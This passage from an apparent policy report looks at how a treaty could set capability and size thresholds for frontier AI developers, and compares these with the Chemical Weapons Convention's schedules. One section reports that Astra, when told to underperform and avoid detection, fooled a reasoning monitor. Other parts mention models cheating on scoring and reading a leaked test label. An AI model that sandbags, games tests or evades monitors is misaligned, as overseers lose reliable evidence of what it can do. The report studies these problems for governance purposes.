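These findings are compatible, because the targets and the effort differed. But OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a system must be to count as hardened. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical level could argue that one browser and one operating system are not many. OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of caution, at some disadvantage to itself, by restricting access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools. It warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including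 work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Anthropic's main thresholds for weapons are CB-1, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which covers new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Once a model reaches these thresholds, Anthropic commits to protections that include automatic filters, access controls and stronger security, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic treats its Opus 5 model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and released Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections.

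Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026 and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not reached CB-2, although it thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such a model might well have met the old threshold.

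Anthropic (2026) says in its policy's version history that it changed the wording to describe the danger better, and the new wording may do so. But the company wrote the threshold, changed it and judged its own model against it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the policy's fifth version in less than five months. OpenAI likewise defines its own levels and decides when a model has reached them.

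*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that developers can revise their safety commitments at will. Under the proposal, developers would still write their own thresholds, stated as model behaviour or test results, but the government would set minimum standards for those thresholds and test the models itself. A treaty could divide the work similarly, with the parties jointly setting the minimum standards.

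### How measurement can decide the legal result

Even a precise pass mark can leave a model's status unclear. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a simulated computer network, which requires 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. If a treaty set the pass mark at 50 percent of attempts, the earlier version would seem to fall below the threshold and the later one above it.

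But ten attempts are a small sample of what a model would do over thousands. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the success rate at which a model has a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding 3 or more times, and the upper end is the rate at which it has a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding 3 or fewer times.

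| Successes | Observed rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 49.7% to 69.7% |

Both intervals for ten attempts include 50 percent, so neither version's status is settled. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would score 3 or lower in about 17 percent of ten-attempt tests and 6 or higher in about 38 percent. Only a score of 0, 1, 9 or 10 would rule out that rate. With a hundred attempts, 30 successes would be enough to show that a model is below the pass mark, but 60 would be not quite enough to show that it is above.

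More attempts reduce this kind of error, but they don't help when the parties disagree about what to count or how to run the test. Four such choices have changed published results a great deal:

| Model and test | What the testers had to choose | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, questions on practical biology | Whether a refusal counts as a failure or a success | 63% | 90% |
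| Astra, ten long hacking scenarios | Average success rate, or share solved at least once | 59% | 90% |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Which software connects the model to the test | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's time horizon | How to score attempts in which the model cheated | 11 hours | Over 270 hours |

OpenAI uses a guide mark of 80 percent for the biology questions, and whether Astra reaches it depends on how its refusals are scored. The company counts refusals as successes, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This is sensible for a capability threshold, since a user might get around the refusals or someone who stole the model might remove them.

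In the hacking scenarios, which Irregular ran, the right measure depends on whether the attacker can retry unnoticed. If so, one success is enough, but the average success rate is more relevant if a defender spots the first failed attempt.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments from the ARC Prize Foundation. It does not measure a dangerous ability, but it shows how much a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Astra's lower score came from a standard harness and its higher score from one with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. With a pass mark of 80 percent, the choice of harness would determine whether the duties applied. A standard harness makes comparisons between developers fairer, but to find out what a model can do when its developer runs it, testers should use the best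 harness available.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. The estimate is higher if cheating attempts count as successes rather than failures. Neither scoring rule is always right, because a model that reads a leaked answer has not shown that it can do the task, but one that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at hacking.

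Models may also remember public tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model builds attacks from known flaws in browser software. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Small errors in a test's design can also make scores unreliable. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some versions of the model had used a label that the designers had left in the software to work out how many answers were correct.

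### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in the tests were not substantial evidence of how it behaves outside them.

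Those tests examined what Astra tends to do, while a capability threshold concerns what it can do. Recognition matters here if it leads a model to hide an ability by underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested sandbagging by instructing Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, which took it below a 75 percent pass mark. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

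OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such findings come largely from experiments in which people told the model to evade monitoring. The findings do not show that Astra has hidden an ability without being told to. But a developer wanting to avoid a treaty's duties could give its model the same instructions, so inspectors would face the problem even if models never sandbag unprompted.

High and low scores should be treated differently because a high score is stronger evidence. If a model breaks into a well-defended system and the testers can repeat the attack, it has the ability. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have chosen poor tools, stopped too early or not noticed that the model was making errors on purpose.

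### Ways to make the threshold more reliable

Drafters can set the pass mark below the level of capability they fear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 took a related approach, allowing ordinary safeguards for a model only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. An earlier version had asked for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin because its methods could not predict it with confidence. A treaty should therefore state the margin as a score on the test, which does not require a forecast.

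Using several tests reduces the chance that one bad test decides the result, but it doesn't remove disputes over scoring. OpenAI has four tests for its High level in biology. Astra exceeds the guide mark on two of them if refusals count as failures and on three if they count as successes. Under a rule that required three passes, its status would depend on how refusals were scored.

Several easy tests also cannot replace a hard one. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's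 later finding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 also points to the dependence on labor-intensive tests.

An early-warning level helps because some duties can begin while the evidence is still uncertain. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it strengthened protection of the weights, extended monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. It made its final finding 25 days later. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the preliminary evidence as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. A treaty whose duties began only with the final finding would have left the model under ordinary protection for those 25 days.

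Testers can also examine saved copies of a model during training. This may reveal a dangerous ability before the run is finished, but not one that comes from post-training.

Compute can serve as the first filter for deciding which models to test. ARI would apply its rules to developers that have started a run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It wants the regulator to switch to a capability-based definition once a workable one exists. Until then, small models need another route into testing.

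### A sample clause

The following clause combines these ideas for one ability. Its figures are illustrative.

> This article concerns the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in fully updated, widely used software without human help. A developer shall submit a model for testing if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if the national authority has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model has this ability. The national authority shall test the model during training, before the developer uses it for other work, before release, and every three months while it remains in use. Testers from another state party shall repeat part of the test. The testers shall choose 20 programs, keep the list secret and give the model five attempts at each, with up to 48 hours per attempt. The developer shall supply its most effective tools and a version of the model that does not refuse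 the task. An attempt succeeds if the testers can repeat the attack on an ordinary copy of the program. One success places a model at the warning level, and five place it at the full level. At the warning level, the developer shall protect the weights against theft, monitor all use and allow a new test within 60 days. At the full level, it shall also keep the model unreleased and isolated until the national authority approves its safeguards.

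The numbers in paragraph 6 leave a margin for chance variation. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 10 percent of them on average has only about a 2 percent chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A model with a true rate of 2 percent would reach the full level about 5 percent of the time, but the warning level 87 percent of the time. The clause would therefore produce many warnings, which is tolerable only because the duties at that level are temporary and fairly light.

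However, attempts at the same program are not really independent. Suppose a model can always break into one program in twenty and never into the rest. There is then a 36 percent chance that the testers' list contains none of the vulnerable programs, in which case the model would score zero however many times it tried. Choosing 100 programs and making one attempt at each would cut that chance to less than 1 percent. Irregular's set of 226 challenges suggests that a test of this size is feasible. At 48 hours each, 100 attempts would take 200 days if run one after another but two days if run at the same time, so the developer should have to provide enough chips to run them all at once.

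The clause also leaves unclear what counts as human help. In Astra's published results, the browser attack took 41 hours in total, within the clause's limit, but Astra adapted it to the official release only after the experts asked it to. A developer could call that request human help and argue that the attempt doesn't count. Paragraph 1 should allow testers to set the goal and correct mistakes in the test, as long as they give no advice about the attack. Astra's two successes would then put it at the warning level, and the remaining attempts would determine whether it reached the full level.

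The ten-person company's distilled model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the clause covers it only if the authority has grounds for suspicion. Requiring developers to name the teacher model would provide some grounds. The authority could also use incident reports and outside researchers' findings once the model is public, though for an open model that would be too late.

Paragraph 4 deals with refusals but not with sandbagging. The clause should give testers access to the developer's training records and logs of internal use. It should also count any confirmed attack outside the test as a success, so that a model that scored zero after breaking into a real company's network would still reach the warning level. If the national authority's testers and the foreign team disagree, the higher level should apply until a technical panel decides, as with a disputed rebuttal.

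## Setting a size threshold by revenue, compute spending or users

Testing a model for dangerous abilities, as the sample clause on hacking requires, can be expensive. A company with billions of dollars in sales can afford it far more easily than a university group. Several laws therefore add a size threshold to a technical one, so that the heaviest duties apply only to large developers.

Lawmakers have measured size by revenue, spending on compute and number of users. Revenue is a proxy for a developer's ability to pay. Compute spending reflects the scale of its training, even if it sells nothing. The number of users reflects how many people a faulty or misused model could reach. A developer can be large by one measure and small by the other two.

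### Revenue in the American laws

SB 53, California's frontier AI law of September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner.

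The revenue test decides which duties a frontier developer has:

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
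| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The basic facts are items such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A developer below $500 million can therefore release a frontier model without telling the public what its risk tests found or whether it ran any.

Illinois uses the same two tests in SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but places more requirements on developers that cross the revenue line. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and one that crosses the line later has 90 days before this requirement applies. New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also copies the $500 million test and makes large developers share the cost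 of running the regulator. All frontier developers in New York must report incidents, but the clause setting fines for failing to do so names only large ones.

The $500 million figure came out of political bargaining in California. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a new revenue test of $100 million, meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. While that version was pending, *SB 53 FAQs* counted only two developers known to meet both the compute and revenue tests. Legislators still raised the figure to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the same committee. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

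On 4 June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft uses the same threshold, placing binding requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also freeze, for three years, state laws on how AI systems are built, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Because the later texts follow California's, their agreement is weak evidence that $500 million is the right figure.

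Revenue is the easiest of the three measures to audit because accountants and tax authorities already examine it for other purposes. If the threshold uses the previous year's revenue, a developer also knows early in the year whether it will count as large for the next twelve months. But sales in this industry can grow tenfold in a year, so the previous year's revenue may greatly understate a developer's current size.

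California's legislature found that models from smaller companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may require further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that "large" applies to "well-resourced" developers. The present test does not cover a company that has raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing, even though such a company is well-resourced in the ordinary sense.

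### Compute spending in New York's first bill

New York's legislature originally used compute spending instead. The bill it passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A frontier model normally had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute.

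The bill priced the compute of the final training run at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, rather than at what the developer actually paid. A company that owned its chips, or trained where electricity was cheap, would have had the same notional cost for the same run as one that rented chips in Virginia. This method would suit a treaty because inspectors would need only the number of chip-hours and would not have to examine foreign salaries, subsidies or electricity contracts.

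However, the result depends heavily on the price per chip-hour. At the $1.80 that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a developer would have to use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million. At $3.60, the same run costs $140 million, well above the threshold. The bill let the developer assess the cost, provided the assessment was reasonable, and did not specify which companies' prices to average.

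A threshold based on compute spending rises in FLOP terms as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so the effective FLOP threshold doubles. This keeps cheap training runs exempt, but each year it also exempts models that would have been among the largest a few years earlier.

Under a separate rule in the bill, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, reports that the purpose was to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. The rule would probably have done less than that, because the bill's duties applied only to large developers. A company that distilled models for $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to reach the $100 million threshold. The rule would mainly have affected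 distilled models from developers that were already large.

Lapowsky and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) both reported, citing people who had seen the document, that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that in later negotiations legislators won faster incident reporting and a new supervisory office but gave up the compute-cost test. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 made the agreed changes.

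Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* quotes the governor's stated reason for building on California's law, which was to create a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change because companies would face fewer conflicting state rules. The governor also faced political pressure. Lapowsky reports that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. A political fund financed by the firm and OpenAI's president was running advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. An anonymous source guessed that the fund had scared the governor, but her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions.

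Neither explanation implies that compute spending is a worse measure of size than revenue. Anyone who wanted uniform rules would have favoured California's test, whatever it was.

### The investors' case for revenue

The most detailed argument for a revenue threshold comes from a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and would benefit if the law exempted them. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that training costs are hard to assign to one company. If one developer spends $40 million on the first large training run and another spends $10 million fine-tuning the result, the second could report $10 million or $50 million. For one of DeepSeek's small distilled models, Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the last training step cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at DeepSeek and Meta cost close to $1 billion.

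Supporters of a revenue threshold argue that revenue shows that people are using a company's product and that the company can afford lawyers and auditors. A threshold based on compute spending could cover a small team that spends most of its investors' money on chips and has nobody who can write an impact assessment.

Assigning costs is a real difficulty, but a rule can settle it. New York's bill counted only the final run, and the European Commission has a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The difficulty is also smallest for the developers likely to pose the greatest danger. In a later conversation, a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller agrees that the large frontier laboratories still build their models entirely themselves. The companies that build on others' models are mostly start-ups, and few of them would spend $100 million on a final run.

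Revenue is also a less reliable sign of a legal department than the argument implies. One company mentioned in the same conversation had few employees but reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about 15 months. Appenzeller and Perault prefer a much higher threshold and speak favourably of a Texas proposal for $100 billion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had revenue close to that in 2025, so that threshold would have exempted two of the leading frontier developers along with the start-ups.

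A more basic objection is that a model can be dangerous before anyone pays for it. Thieves can steal its weights during training, and it can escape its developer's control during a test. A leading developer can also remain below a revenue threshold for a long time, as Anthropic's history shows.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, the model took the top score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A rule like California's would have applied its $500 million threshold to Anthropic's 2023 revenue. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that annualised revenue grew from zero to about $100 million during that year. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so if sales were rising, the total for 2023 was below $100 million, less than a fifth of the threshold.

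By Amodei's account, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $1 billion at the end of 2024. If it grew at a constant rate over the year, sales for 2024 came to about $390 million. On that estimate, Anthropic would have stayed below the threshold throughout 2025 and become a large developer only in January 2026, almost two years after it led the index. Amazon's and Google's revenue would probably not have counted towards the threshold, because although they had agreed to invest billions in Anthropic, they took minority stakes, which do not ordinarily give control.

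Claude 3 Opus is an imperfect example, because leading an index does not make a model dangerous and California's law would not have covered the model anyway. According to Maldonado, no model passed the law's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP until Grok 3 in February 2025. New York's compute-cost test would have excluded Claude 3 Opus for the same reason. But the delay comes from the revenue rule itself, so it would also affect a developer whose model did exceed the compute threshold.

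The delay could be indefinite for a company that does not plan to sell anything. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion without offering a product. A spending test could cover such a company as soon as it began a large training run.

### Users in Europe and South Korea

The EU's Digital Services Act classifies platforms and search engines as "very large" if they have at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, and requires them to assess and reduce their risks. User numbers suit that purpose because harms such as the spread of illegal content grow with the audience.

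Platforms count their own users and must publish the result every six months. The European Commission decides whether a platform is very large, and it can use other evidence if it doubts the company's figure. The fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million should count, because the rest had not seen products from outside sellers. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count every user, because Zalando could not show which ones had seen those products. A treaty could adopt the same principle so that developers could not gain by keeping poor records.

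South Korea uses both revenue and user thresholds. Under the decree that implements its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions: total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. The company only has to name someone the authorities can contact, so wrongly including a company does it little harm, and a low threshold with several alternatives is reasonable.

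User counts work less well for the risks of frontier training. A model that its developer uses only internally has no outside users, even if it runs thousands of autonomous agents. User counts are also ambiguous when a developer sells access to companies that build the model into their own products. If 800 businesses do this and their apps reach 60 million people, the developer could report 800 users or 60 million, and it may not know the larger number. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this difficulty by counting business users when the Commission considers designating a model.

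Another weakness of a user threshold is that a developer learns how many users it has only after release. The threshold can therefore trigger duties such as warning the public, handling complaints or keeping a local representative, but not a duty to protect weights or test a model during training.

### State laboratories, company groups and free weights

A government laboratory could train one of the world's most capable models and remain outside all these tests, because it may have no sales or public users and its budget may be secret. Even if it had revenue, the laws in New York and Illinois would not apply, because they define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. A state legislature may have good reasons not to regulate federal agencies, but a treaty that copied this definition would exempt military programmes, which other governments may fear most. A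 public laboratory can draw on the treasury, so inability to pay is no reason to exempt it. A treaty should apply its full duties to public bodies at the technical threshold, without any size test.

A revenue test doesn't reliably exempt academics, even though this is often one of its purposes. A large research university may take in billions of dollars a year from fees, grants and hospitals. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, California's test would probably make it a large frontier developer. New York exempts universities in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a public research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California has no such exemption.

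The rule on affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the threshold by developing AI through a small subsidiary. If a retailer with sales of $50 billion owns a twelve-person laboratory, the retailer's revenue counts and the laboratory is classed as large. Partial ownership is harder to classify. The three state laws do not specify how large a stake amounts to control, so a company that owns 40 percent of a developer and supplies all its chips might or might not be an affiliate.

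New York and Illinois require privately held large developers to disclose everyone who owns 5 percent or more. These disclosures would help a regulator identify affiliates, but only developers that already count as large must file them. A developer that wrongly treats itself as independent would not have to disclose the owners who put it over the size threshold. A treaty should require ownership disclosures from every developer above the compute threshold.

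A developer can also sell a model outright. New York's first bill transferred the duties to the buyer if the seller gave up all its rights. The amended law defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model, and its definitions contain no rule about buyers. A company of any size could therefore buy a finished frontier model and use it without becoming a frontier developer.

A revenue threshold easily covers developers that publish their weights for free if they have another large business. Meta gave away its Llama models while earning far more than $500 million a year from advertising. A start-up or charity funded by investment or donations could publish an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. Counting users does not solve this problem, because a download may serve one person or a company with millions of customers, and people can copy the weights without going back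 to the developer. Compute spending is a better measure here, since the developer has to obtain the computing power before it can give the model away.

### Money and accounts across borders

California can set its threshold in dollars because its companies keep their accounts in dollars. A treaty has to convert the figure into other currencies, so a shift in exchange rates can change whether a developer counts as large even when nothing about the company or its models has changed. For example, a Chinese developer with sales of 3.6 billion yuan would be above a $500 million threshold at 7.0 yuan to the dollar ($514 million) but below it at 7.3 ($493 million).

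Using the year's average exchange rate would remove the effect of daily movements but not of a lasting change. The treaty could also keep treating a developer as large until it has been below the threshold for two consecutive years. This would prevent duties from starting and stopping as exchange rates move, and would give developers less reason to delay a December contract until January.

Inflation lowers the real value of any fixed sum. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, a $500 million threshold is worth about $372 million in original dollars and covers smaller companies than its drafters intended. The Montreal Convention of 1999, on airlines' liability to passengers, addresses this problem by adjusting its limits for inflation. The limits are in Special Drawing Rights, a unit whose value the International Monetary Fund derives from five major currencies. They come up for review every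 five years, and if inflation has exceeded 10 percent, they rise unless a majority of the parties objects. One limit has risen from 100,000 units to 151,880 in this way, without each state having to ratify an amendment.

Adjusting for inflation does not correct for price differences between countries. A developer that charges a fifth of its American rival's price can serve five times as many people before reaching the same revenue. City & State points out that a revenue test tends to miss Chinese developers, which generally earn less. Lower thresholds for countries with lower prices would reduce this gap but bring back duties that differ by country. A standard compute price, like the one in New York's first bill, avoids the problem because it values the same amount of computing equally wherever the run takes place.

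Developers with identical sales can also report different revenue. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $120 million. The developer may report revenue of $600 million or $480 million, depending on which company controls the service. The American state laws use the term "gross revenues" without defining it, and financial years do not always match the calendar year that these laws specify. A treaty annex should state whether revenue includes the cloud company's share and which twelve months apply.

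Some developers, such as DeepSeek, publish no accounts. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder. If he controls both, California's rule on affiliates would count their revenue together, but neither publishes the figures a foreign government would need to calculate the total. The developer's home government could certify the total, but other states would have to trust it.

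A rebuttable presumption would be more reliable. Any developer above the compute threshold would count as large unless it gave the national authority audited accounts showing that its whole group's revenue was below the revenue threshold. The authority would send the auditor's certificate to the other parties, and any of them could ask for a second auditor. A small company would have to pay for an audit, but investors often require one anyway. A developer could keep its accounts secret if it accepted the duties of a large one.

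## Arranging duties in tiers: the chemical weapons schedules

California's frontier law and the EU's AI Act each impose one set of duties on all the developers they cover and heavier duties above a second threshold. These levels are called tiers. Each tier is a band between two thresholds and has its own duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 states parties, has a much more detailed system. It sorts chemicals by danger and civilian use, then increases the duties with the amount a site handles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects the countries' declarations and sends inspectors.

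### A ban with no lower limit

The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; law enforcement; and military uses that do not rely on poisoning people. A plastics factory may therefore legally hold a thousand tonnes of a poisonous gas, even though a single gram of nerve agent made to kill someone is a weapon.

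A stated purpose is easy to fake, so Article II also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with that purpose. If a dye factory needs two tonnes of an ingredient a year and is storing fifty, its owner has to account for the rest.

The ban also covers chemicals that are not on any of the Convention's lists. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that had not yet been listed, but using it was already illegal. This breadth matters more as chemists get better tools. The OPCW warned in March 2026 that AI could lower the barrier to designing harmful chemicals (Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*). A new poison designed with AI would fall under the ban without any change to the treaty.

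States also had to give up what they already had. By August 2025, they had destroyed 74 of the 97 declared weapons factories and converted the other 23 to peaceful use, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

### The schedules and their thresholds

Inspectors cannot visit every place that handles a toxic chemical, so the treaty uses three lists, called schedules, to determine which sites they check. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

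Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and is also a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals also pose a risk, but industry may make them in bulk. One is phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make common plastics. A fourth group covers factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

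| Chemicals | State must declare a site above | Inspectors may routinely visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | 100 g a year | 100 g a year |
| Schedule 1, for protection against chemical weapons | Any amount | Any amount |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals (part A) | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
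| Schedule 2, precursors (part B) | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* also sets out upper limits for Schedule 1. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year. It normally has to produce them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. It may approve one other site to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, such as testing gas masks. Research and medical sites may also make up to 10 kilograms a year each. A research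 or medical laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to make declarations or admit inspectors.

National law can be stricter. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* requires a licence to make or possess any Schedule 1 chemical. A British laboratory working with five grams therefore avoids the international paperwork but still needs a licence.

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to any site that produces, processes or consumes the chemical, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. A factory that buys a precursor and uses it up therefore counts, as does the one that made it. For Schedule 3, only production counts, according to the same website's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, so the many factories that only use a bulk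 chemical do not count.

The last two rows of the table come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold because many chemical weapons contain these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

Without a separate rule for mixtures, a tanker of solvent with a trace of a listed chemical would count. A state generally need not declare mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. It must declare them if the chemical is easy enough to recover, and its total amount large enough, to pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. The parties set the percentage cut-offs separately in guidelines. The cut-off for Schedule 3 is 30 percent, according to Wallonia's *Schedule 3 products*.

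### One plant at three levels of production

Suppose a plant makes thiodiglycol for printing inks. This is a part B precursor, so the thresholds are 1 and 10 tonnes.

At 800 kilograms a year, the state does not have to declare the plant, and inspectors do not routinely visit. The state still reports national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), these totals have no minimum amount in Britain, so they would include a British plant's 800 kilograms.

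At 6 tonnes, the state must declare the plant's owner, its exact location, how much it makes and what the chemical is for. It does this once before the year begins and again after it ends. If the owner decides during the year to make more than planned, the state must declare the extra production at least five days before it starts.

At 40 tonnes, the plant is also open to routine inspection, and the first visit is due within a year. Inspectors may arrive on 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the plant's records with its declaration, check that nobody has diverted the precursor, and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Cutting production just before a visit does not exempt the plant, because the thresholds also apply to each of the previous three years. If it makes 40 tonnes in 2026 and 800 kilograms a year afterwards, it stays open to inspection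 until the end of 2029.

Six tonnes of another chemical would have different consequences. A site making 6 tonnes of phosgene would have nothing to declare, but one making 6 tonnes of BZ would face inspections. Making 6 tonnes of sarin would put the country in breach of the treaty, whatever the purpose.

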